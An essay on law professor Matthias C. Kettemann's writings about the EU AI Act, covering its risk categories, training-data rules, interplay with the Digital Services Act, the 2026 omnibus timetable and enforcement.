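# Matthias C. Kettemann's analysis and critique of the EU AI Act

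## Kettemann, his writings on AI law, and the rules of the AI Act

Matthias C. Kettemann is a professor of law at the University of Innsbruck in Austria who works on the law of the internet, online platforms and new technologies. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It sets stricter duties for uses of AI that the legislators judged more dangerous. Kettemann lectures on the Act and had a place in the consultation on the code of practice for its rules on large models, but he has not written a major work on it. His views are spread across a textbook chapter, a policy paper, some case studies and a few essays, most of which he wrote with colleagues.

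### Career and main works

Kettemann holds the chair for Innovation, Theory and Philosophy of Law in Innsbruck and heads research on new technologies and the future of law at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, according to the institute's profile, *Matthias C. Kettemann*. He also directs a programme on how rules emerge in online spaces at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (also known as the Hans Bredow Institute) in Hamburg. He has advised the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OSCE, and has repeatedly appeared as an expert in the German parliament.

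Kettemann studied law in Graz, Geneva and at Harvard, and wrote his doctorate on the legal status of the individual in international law. In 2014 he joined a research cluster on "normative orders" at Goethe University Frankfurt, where he wrote his habilitation (the second thesis that qualifies German and Austrian academics for a chair) on the normative order of the internet. This is also the title of his 2020 book with Oxford University Press, in which he argues that the internet already has an order of rules. That order includes private rules as much as public ones, from treaties and national statutes to companies' terms of service and technical standards. In his theory, the legitimacy of any rule depends on whether its makers can justify it by the order's shared aims and values, as well as on who issued it.

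His other large reference work is a 2024 commentary on the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, which he edited with T. Mast, S. Dreyer and W. Schulz. It explains the two statutes article by article for practising lawyers. Kettemann co-wrote the entries on Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA, which deal with recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a platform's users see. The Digital Markets Act restricts a small number of very large "gatekeeper" companies to keep digital markets open to competitors.

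The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets the duties of online intermediaries. Kettemann's (2024) lecture slides on whether law can protect democratic discourse, *Kann Recht demokratische Diskurse schützen*, present these duties as layers. All intermediary services have basic duties, hosting services have more, online platforms have more still, and very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the most. Hosting services must let people report illegal content and must explain their decisions to remove or restrict posts. Platforms must prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content, and users can take disputed moderation decisions to an out-of-court settlement body. The very large services must also assess the systemic risks they create, reduce them where necessary,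 and give researchers access to data. National coordinators supervise most services (in Austria, the media authority KommAustria), while the European Commission has the main responsibility for the very large ones.

### The texts that bear on the AI Act

HIIG's publication list for Kettemann has 200 entries since 2019, none with the AI Act in its title. The main subjects are platforms, online speech and human rights. The first entry with AI regulation in its title is a six-page chapter he wrote alone on how democracies regulate platforms and AI. It dates from 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act.

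Kettemann's main text of legal analysis is "European Approaches to the Regulation of Digital Technologies", a chapter he wrote with M. Müller for a 2024 textbook on digital humanism. The two published a German chapter with the equivalent title in 2025. A textbook chapter is good evidence of how its authors classify and explain a law, but weaker evidence of what they would change, because its main purpose is to teach students the rules. Kettemann's 2024 article with F. Rachinger and C. Voithofer, on the need for training data that reflects social diversity, is narrower but concerns a matter the Act regulates.

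Policy analysis comes mainly from a paper that Kettemann and Müller wrote in 2024 for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Social Democrats, on the challenges of putting the EU's new digital law into practice. Recommendations belong in a policy paper of this kind. The case studies date from 2025 and concern human oversight of automated decisions: a conference paper on consumer lending, and a code of conduct for content moderation. Their evidence concerns how people and machines work together in particular settings, so it can help assess whether one of the Act's requirements is workable, but not the Act as a whole. The views in these studies are also harder to attribute to Kettemann personally, since he is the sixth of seven authors on the lending paper.

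His public arguments include a 2023 essay on ethical limits for AI in *Herder Korrespondenz*, a Catholic monthly, and a 2026 blog post with F. Efferenn that treats AI as a question of responsibility rather than apocalypse. The 2023 essay reflects his own views more clearly because he wrote it alone, but it came out before the EU had settled the text of the Act, so it does not assess the final law.

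Of the 204 lectures by Kettemann that HIIG lists, three name the Act in their titles: one from July 2023 on explainable AI in the DSA and the AI Act, one from April 2025 on what the Act means for universities, and one from 5 May 2026 on the Act's key elements, for a training programme in digitalisation research. He has taught the subject since before the Act became law, but the lecture titles are not evidence of his views on it.

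The slides on democratic discourse are more useful, because their content is public. They come from a lecture in Innsbruck on 25 October 2024, less than three months after the Act came into force. Two of the 46 slides deal with the Act, and both draw on official websites, those of the Commission and the Austrian regulator RTR. Kettemann describes a risk-based approach with four levels and does not criticise that design. An overview slide has the Act applying from early 2026, which was wrong even then, as the general date was 2 August 2026. He is more critical of the technology. Four further slides introduce generative AI as a "new player" that produces text and images by statistical prediction, without understanding the content. He warns of deception and of bias from training data that nobody has examined critically, and adds that people cannot fully explain or control such systems, which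 are neither neutral nor objective. His conclusions ask for effective implementation of AI rules on platforms, more diverse data and more algorithmic transparency. In the slides, he thus sets out what AI governance should aim for, but hardly assesses whether the AI Act achieves it.

HIIG lists Kettemann as a member of the Commission's plenary on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in the working groups on assessing and on mitigating systemic risk. The code is voluntary and helps developers of large models show that they comply with the Act. His membership involved him in the most technical part of the law, but it does not make him responsible for any particular passage in the code.

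### How the Act works

The Act mostly regulates AI systems by their use. The same technique can carry no special duties in a video game but strict ones in hiring. One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit was treated unfairly.

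The top level of risk consists of prohibited practices, of which there are now nine:

- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
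- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The short names hide conditions and exceptions. Police use of real-time identification, for example, remains possible in some narrowly defined situations.

Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because someone uses it in a listed sensitive area. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so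 that a competent person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also check that it meets these requirements. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, has lighter duties, including following the instructions and assigning suitable people to oversee the system. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it sells a third party's system under its own brand, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use.

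Transparency duties apply below this level. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Most systems pose minimal risk and are subject to no special duties under these headings.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are hard to regulate by use because a developer cannot know every use in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts, the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the Act regulates systems by risk and models by capability. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy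 and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) saw this chapter as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, which might ease the worry that regulators always lag behind the technology. They left open whether the rules are enforceable, democratically legitimate and durable.

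Supervision is divided the same way. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the early end of the governing coalition in late 2024. A ministry draft from September 2025 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency.

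### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties in the listed areas were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly called the "digital omnibus" on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, known as stand-alone systems, and in August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

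The amendment did not stop the rest of the clock. As the privacy think tank FPF (2026) notes, the Act's general application date stayed where it was. Generative systems received only a short transition: the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that those already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output, while newer ones had to comply at once. In December 2026 the timetable looks like this:

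| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on sexual imagery; marking of output by older generative systems (from 2 December) |
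| 2 August 2027 | At least one working regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Kettemann's texts from 2024 and 2025 predate the amendment, and the lending study concerns credit scoring, where the Act's high-risk duties will not apply for another year.

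Lawyers disagree about how much the omnibus changed apart from the dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several substantive changes: new prohibited content, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. These mostly don't address Raposo's complaint about the burden of the high-risk rules, because the main change to those rules was the delay.

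## His reading of the Act's risk categories, general-purpose models and fundamental rights

### The categories in the textbook chapter

Müller and Kettemann (2024), in *European Approaches to the Regulation of Digital Technologies*, explain the AI Act to students as one part of the EU's platform law. They sort the EU's digital statutes by which aspect of platforms each regulates. The Digital Services Act deals with platforms' power over society, the Digital Markets Act with their economic power, and two data laws with data, the "oil" of the platform economy. The AI Act comes last, under platforms' "tools". This grouping suits a chapter on platforms, but it makes the Act look narrower than it is, since the Act also covers hospitals, banks and police forces that use AI.

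The chapter covers the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Müller and Kettemann finished it in mid-2023, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. It does not discuss general-purpose models.

They describe three regulated groups of AI systems and one unregulated group. The proposal prohibits "unacceptable" systems, including those that influence people's free will and those that government agencies use for social scoring. "Low-risk" systems, including those that interact with people, recognise emotions or generate deepfakes, are subject only to transparency duties. No duties apply to "risk-free" systems, such as spam filters.

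High-risk systems fall between the prohibited and the low-risk ones. Annex II of the proposal (Annex I in the final Act) lists the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk, and Annex III lists eight areas of use, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Müller and Kettemann stress that the systems covered by Annex III are risky because of the area in which they are used, not because of the systems themselves.

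According to the chapter, an engineer cannot tell from the code whether software is high-risk, because a program that sorts emails into spam and non-spam may work in much the same way as one that sorts job applications. The legal classification depends on the "intended purpose", which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, however, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider has to document why this exception applies. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability.

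The groups also overlap more than the chapter's scheme suggests. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Deployers must also tell people that they are exposed to it. The transparency duties can therefore apply on top of the high-risk duties, though for some less risky systems they are the only duties.

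### Human rights as the yardstick

In the second half of the chapter, Müller and Kettemann assess EU law by the standards of digital humanism, a movement that wants human values to shape technology. Its founding text, the Vienna Manifesto, calls for effective laws based on broad public debate and for action against technology monopolies. It also refers to human rights, and on that basis they ask how the EU's platform law protects those rights. For the EU, the relevant rights are set out in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights.

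Müller and Kettemann's main legal concept is "horizontal binding", the application of fundamental rights between private parties. Traditionally, fundamental rights bind the state in its dealings with citizens, while private parties are treated as equals, each with rights of its own. Müller and Kettemann argue that the power of the large platforms has put this equality in doubt and that the DSA responds to the imbalance. Article 14(4) of the DSA requires platforms to take account of users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, when they moderate content and handle complaints.

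Müller and Kettemann's examples from the AI Act proposal are weaker. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, cite fundamental rights as a reason for the prohibitions. Providers of high-risk systems must describe the risks to fundamental rights in the information they supply, and human oversight is meant to protect those rights. These are mostly duties about how to build and document a product. None obliges a company to respect a particular person's rights when making a decision, as Article 14(4) of the DSA does. Müller and Kettemann do not draw this contrast themselves, but it follows from their examples.

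The proposal let the Commission add uses to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed there, and Article 7 of the final Act has the same limit. Their statement that new AI systems must count as high-risk if they harm fundamental rights therefore goes too far. If a harmful use appears outside those areas, the Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act before the high-risk duties can apply.

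Müller and Kettemann conclude that binding platforms to fundamental rights is in line with the manifesto, and they call the new rules a "solid basis" for dealing with the problems of digitalisation. Their doubts concern enforcement, including whether authorities will have enough technical knowledge. They do not criticise the risk categories or ask whether a risk-based law is a good way to protect rights.

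### What the final Act added

The final Act goes further than the proposal on several points relevant to this standard. The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, while the final ban also covers private companies. The ban applies when someone rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal but is classed as high-risk.

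Article 27 introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this is likely to affect, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to assess and price risks in life and health insurance. Most other private deployers are exempt.

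The proposal gave people affected by AI decisions no rights of their own. Article 86 of the final Act lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 85 also lets people complain to the supervisory authority.

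Articles 27 and 86 come closer than anything in the proposal to the horizontal binding that Müller and Kettemann found in the DSA. They require deployers to consider the people affected by their decisions and to answer to them afterwards. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they depend on the risk categories.

The chapter on general-purpose models, Articles 51 to 56, is the largest addition. Article 53 applies to all providers of these models, but free and open-source models are exempt from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A provider whose model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic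 risk based on other criteria, such as its capabilities and number of users. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them adversarially, by trying to make them fail or cause harm.

### One model, three companies

A language model has no fixed use, so Annex III misses it until someone gives it a purpose from the list.

Suppose that one company develops a language model, a second builds a tool on it that ranks applications, and a third uses the tool to hire staff. The model is subject to the general-purpose rules from the start. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The exception in Article 6(3) does not help the second company, since ranking applicants involves profiling. From December 2027, when the high-risk duties start for such tools, the duties fall as follows:

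| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; further duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check the data (Article 10); write instructions; design the tool for human oversight; assess its conformity before sale |
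| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the tool; keep its logs for at least six months; inform staff and applicants; explain decisions on request (Article 86) |

The software company has most of the obligations, and it can assess a recruitment tool's conformity itself, without an outside body. If it also retrains the model, it may become a provider of a general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from 2025 set the threshold for this at roughly a third of the computation used to train the original model, which few companies in its position will reach.

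A rejected job applicant's protection under the Act depends partly on who the employer is. A city council must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses an AI hiring tool, but a private retailer doesn't have to, even if it has ten times as many applicants. Both must explain their decisions on request.

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, as Mills points out. If a manager pastes job applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer has put the chatbot to a high-risk use and takes on those duties under Article 25. It is badly placed to fulfil them, because it did not design the system and knows little about its training data. The chatbot's original provider has to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. I expect such breaches to be among the more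 common ones, because pasting applications into a chatbot takes a few minutes and needs no purchase.

### Diverse training data and Article 10

Kettemann has paid more attention to training data than to most other matters the Act regulates. HIIG's *Matthias C. Kettemann, Prof. Dr. LL.M. (Harvard)* lists his 2024 article with Rachinger and Voithofer in the Austrian journal *jusIT*. Its thesis is stated in its German title, which translates as "Beyond data monocultures: on the need for diversity-sensitive training data".

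Kettemann illustrates the concern in his lecture slides from the same year, which open with AI-generated pictures for the prompts "An Indian person" and "A Mexican person". The pictures come from the news site Rest of World's investigation of national stereotypes. He closes by calling for more diverse data to expose and reduce the harmful effects of bias.

Article 10 of the Act addresses biased data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the setting where it will be used, such as the region. Providers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take measures against them and identify gaps in the data. Under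 strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. The 2026 omnibus widened this permission.

Much of this fits the thesis of the *jusIT* article, but representative data need not be diverse. If a group makes up one per cent of the population, it also makes up one per cent of a perfectly representative data set, which may be too few examples for a system to learn from. An accurate record of a company's past hiring decisions can also teach a system to repeat the discrimination in them. The duty to look for bias helps with past discrimination, and the wording on groups may help with underrepresented ones, but the Act sets no minimum for either. *The AI Act's gender gap*, published in Internet Policy Review, similarly criticises the Act for requiring representative data without ensuring diversity, and for giving developers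 no technical solutions for complying.

The bigger limit is that Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. An image generator is not normally one, so the article does not cover the pictures with which Kettemann opens his lecture. Article 53 requires the provider of the underlying model to publish a summary of its training content, but it does not require that content to be representative. Crowell & Moring's *Why Are They All So Hot?* (2024), a law firm's note on AI images of queer people, concludes that the Act and EU data protection law are poorly equipped to make training data less stereotypical. Providers of models with systemic risk could treat discrimination as one of the risks they have to assess, but the code of practice names only four that every signatory must examine: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and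 nuclear weapons.

The same gap affects the recruitment tool. The software company has to meet Article 10, but most of what the tool has learned comes from the model developer's data. The developer must tell the company the type and origin of that data but doesn't have to guarantee its quality. It is unclear how far Article 10 covers the original training data. In practice, the software company can choose good data for its own adjustments and test whether the tool ranks comparable applicants differently by sex or origin.

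More diverse data would not solve the whole problem either. As FlowingData's *National identity stereotypes through generative AI* (2024) explains, image generators look for patterns in their data and often discard outliers in favour of the dominant trend. A generator can therefore keep producing the same type of person even when its training data contains many others. Developers can correct for this in the finished product, but they can also overcorrect, as Google did in early 2024 when Gemini forced diversity into its pictures.

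The data hardly exists for some groups, such as disabled people, whom Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, discusses in detail. The subgroups are small and differ greatly from one another, and people's unusual circumstances make them easy to identify in a data set. For some subgroups, representative data may be practically impossible to get without very extensive collection, which has its own drawbacks. A demand for diversity-sensitive data therefore sometimes conflicts with privacy, and Article 10 leaves it to the provider to balance the two in the first instance.

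### Is the Act really risk-based?

Müller and Kettemann cite a 2021 assessment by the law professor Martin Ebers and colleagues when they describe the proposal as risk-based. Ebers has since argued that the final Act is not truly risk-based. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Taking this definition seriously would mean using evidence to estimate both for each kind of system, then weighing the result against the system's benefits. Ebers finds that the legislators largely did neither. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. The Parliament and the Council then added more categories with little justification.

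Müller and Kettemann present classification by area of use as the logic of Annex III. Ebers considers it one of the Annex's main faults because it replaces an assessment of the actual risk. He expects too much regulation in some places and too little in others. A tool that finds duplicates in a data set can fall under Annex III because of the sector where it is used, and its provider then has to show that an exception applies. A health application that does not legally count as a medical device can escape the high-risk duties even though it may harm patients. He also argues that the Act defines AI so broadly that simple, predictable software bears the same burden as machine learning.

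He is just as critical of the rules for general-purpose models. He argues that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and that the threshold of 10^25 operations was political, because France and Germany wanted to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. The Act also offers no clear way to justify a risk by its benefits, whereas EU law on medical devices does. This matters for a diagnostic system that is more accurate than the alternatives but whose reasoning nobody can follow.

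The human rights standard in the textbook chapter suggests a reply, though Müller and Kettemann do not make it. If the law's purpose is to protect rights, an applicant's protection against discrimination should not depend on whether the tool saves employers more money than it costs the people it wrongly rejects. Legislators also should not have to wait for statistics on harm, because the people affected often cannot find out that an AI system was involved. On this view, it is reasonable to list the areas in which decisions affect people's lives most and to impose duties there in advance.

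Ebers accepts part of this. He objects that a risk-based law is a poor way to protect fundamental rights, because risk analysis uses averages across society, so severe harm to a few individuals can count as negligible, whereas an interference with a right is either lawful or unlawful. This objection is hard to reconcile with his call for more weighing of risks against benefits, which would make the averaging worse. He also slightly overstates the contrast between risk analysis and rights. The Charter allows most rights to be limited where this is proportionate, so courts routinely weigh rights against other interests. But they do so case by case, and whoever limits the right has to justify it.

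I think the rights-based reply justifies the strict duties in areas such as hiring and credit. It is a much weaker defence of the computation threshold or the Act's treatment of predictable software, because there Ebers objects to what the rules target, not to the value of rights. It also raises a problem for the Act's defenders, because someone whose rights are at stake outside the eight areas gets neither an impact assessment under Article 27 nor an explanation under Article 86.

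Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of the Act without a new law. It can change the entries in Annex III and the conditions for exceptions, replace the computation threshold with better indicators, and issue guidelines that set lighter requirements for predictable systems. He wants it to base these changes on evidence and to treat benefits as a separate criterion.

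## The Act alongside platform law, and whether it can be enforced

Kettemann and Müller set out their doubts about enforcement in more detail in their October 2024 policy paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. The paper deals mainly with the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and mentions the AI Act in a few sentences and in the last of its three recommendations.

### The 2024 policy paper

Kettemann and Müller mainly argue that the new laws give states more influence and users much better legal protection, though at first only on paper. One reason is that the DSA names the risks that very large services must reduce but, unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, gives them little guidance on how to do it. Kettemann and Müller expect companies to learn what the Commission wants by trial and error, through the proceedings it opens against them. Research offers limited help because nobody fully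 understands how a technical change to a platform affects disinformation, discrimination or media diversity.

They also see problems in how the DSA divides work between authorities. A service answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its EU seat, often Ireland, but which content is illegal depends on national law. Germany's Federal Network Agency may therefore have to judge a post under French law. It shares the work in Germany with the state media authorities, the data protection authorities and the federal criminal police, and Kettemann and Müller fear that these bodies will not share information with each other. Austria, by contrast, has in effect one authority. Their model for cooperation is the German competition authority's case against Facebook. The authority took data protection law into account in that case, and the European Court of Justice approved of its doing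 so.

The recommendation on AI is to implement the rules for AI on platforms effectively and to build much more AI expertise to support this. Kettemann and Müller use recommender systems as their example because the DSA, the DMA, the Data Act and the AI Act each regulate a different aspect of them. They write that one has to read the AI Act together with the DSA on this point. Kettemann repeated the headings of all three recommendations word for word in his Innsbruck lecture the same month, so it is safe to attribute them to him personally.

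### One feed under two laws

If a video app with 60 million monthly users in the EU ranks the clips in its feed by machine learning, Article 27 of the DSA requires the company to explain in its terms and conditions the main ranking criteria, how users can change them, and the reasons for their relative importance. Because the app is a very large online platform, Article 38 also requires it to offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. Kettemann annotated these two articles with colleagues in the 2024 commentary. Under Article 34, the company must examine at least once a year how the feed's design contributes to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds, for example by testing and adapting the ranking.

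Suppose the feed keeps showing extreme diet videos to fourteen-year-olds. The company should have found this in its yearly assessment and changed something, though the DSA leaves the choice of remedy largely to the company. An outside auditor, whom the company selects and pays, checks whether the company met these duties, and the Commission can require it to explain how the ranking works.

The AI Act adds little to this. The feed can count as an AI system, since the Act's definition mentions recommendations as one type of output, but the high-risk duties do not apply to it. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the Annex III list of high-risk systems, but the final list leaves them out. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities can apply, but only if the feed distorts people's behaviour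 and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The diet videos would be a hard case. If the same app has a tool for targeting job advertisements, however, that tool is high-risk under the recruitment entry in Annex III.

Kettemann and Müller do not name a provision of the AI Act that applies to recommender systems, although the final text had been public for months when their paper came out. Reading the two laws together is sound advice, but for an ordinary feed nearly all the relevant law is in the DSA. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues mention recommender systems among the cases where the two laws' transparency duties may overlap. This overlap is small because social media feeds are not on the high-risk list.

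The DSA's duties are hard to enforce too. At a May 2025 press briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Regulierung sozialer Medien und Tech-Giganten* (2025), Kettemann discussed the Commission's investigation of TikTok. After a case in Romania, the Commission was examining whether TikTok had done enough about the risk that bots and its recommender system could be used to manipulate elections. It had quickly told TikTok to preserve its data. But Kettemann pointed out that illegitimate influence on an election is much harder to prove than the sale of unsafe products, which the Commission suspected was happening on the online marketplace Temu. The DSA's Articles 34 and 35 partly get around this difficulty, because the Commission can show that a company's risk assessment was inadequate without proving that the feed changed any votes.

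### Large models inside large platforms

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI systems and models that companies build into very large platforms and search engines come under the DSA's risk management along with the rest of the service. The company is then presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. If Meta builds its own language model into Instagram, for instance, it should not have to assess the same risk twice.

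The presumption is weaker than it looks because it appears only in a recital, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no rights or duties of their own. It also covers a model only to the extent that the model is part of the platform. If Meta releases the same model for others to build on, Meta still has its duties for those uses.

Systemic risk also means different things in the two laws. Karathanasis explains in *AI Act and DSA* that the AI Act ties it to a model's capabilities and to effects that spread along the value chain, while the DSA addresses risks at the platform level. A DSA assessment of elections and child protection would do little to show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Of the four risks singled out in the code of practice, only harmful manipulation clearly overlaps with the DSA's list. The exception in recital 118 therefore covers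 most of the risks that the AI Act's rules for the most capable models are meant to prevent.

### Chatbots and the DSA

When Kettemann and Müller published their paper, no chatbot was subject to the DSA's strictest duties. That changed on 31 August 2026, when the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

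Lawyers had argued for years about whether the DSA could cover chatbots. It regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and the user contributes only the prompt. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), published four months before the decision, Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo argue for applying the DSA, or a special regime based on it, despite this problem. Their "stick-and-carrot" approach would apply the DSA's duties on risk assessment and transparency and its system of trusted flaggers, and in return offer the liability exemption for hosting services. Under that exemption, a host is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out.

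Bassini and Palumbo's best argument for the stick concerns the difference between a model and a product. If a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves, the developer can test the model with prompts about self-harm and filter its output. But the product also needs safeguards, such as showing warnings, ending the conversation or calling the emergency services. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the model and largely leave out the product. Bassini and Palumbo also find it paradoxical that the DSA would cover Grok because it is part of the platform X, but not a standalone chatbot.

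The exemption is harder to defend, because it treats text written by a company's own model as if a user had posted it. A person defamed by a chatbot would have to notify the company first, and would usually get no damages for harm done before then. Bassini and Palumbo admit that it is doubtful whether such text counts as third-party content, but they defend the exemption as a pragmatic solution that would help smaller providers in particular.

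The Commission chose a narrower route, through ChatGPT's search function. Recital 119 of the AI Act had already described a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer as a possible search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million, more than three times the DSA's threshold. But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess along with the search engine.

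Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision more narrowly, as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. She adds that the platform label would have brought liability protection. If she is right, OpenAI has the obligations without that protection, and a conversation about self-harm that never triggers a search could still be covered by neither law.

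Neither the policy paper nor Kettemann's lecture slides take a position on whether the DSA covers chatbots. Tobias Mast, a lawyer who works at the same Hamburg institute as Kettemann and edited the DSA commentary with him, discusses the decision in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026). He considers the classification defensible and expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine. These are Mast's views and not necessarily Kettemann's.

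According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has proposed using the DSA for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to elections and minors, and the AI Act for how OpenAI builds and trains the model. OpenAI's documentation under the AI Act could then inform its DSA risk assessment without replacing it. Böswald sees the main remaining gap inside the Commission, where she wants the DSA team and the AI Office to connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Kettemann and Müller had asked for similar cooperation between Germany's authorities.

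### Who enforces the AI Act

Kettemann and Müller worry that the Commission has almost exclusive responsibility for enforcing the DMA, and add in passing that the same is true of the AI Act. They cite EU competition law as a precedent. The EU centralised enforcement in Brussels in the 1960s, then returned part of it to national authorities in the early 2000s because the Commission had too few staff and its proceedings took too long.

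The aside is right about the rules for general-purpose models, over which Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power, but not about most of the Act's other rules, which national authorities enforce. A hospital or an employer that breaks the Act will normally hear from an authority in its own country. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities both began enforcing the rules that applied from 2 August.

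But the law has since moved in the direction they feared. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine. The 2026 omnibus enlarged the Office's role.

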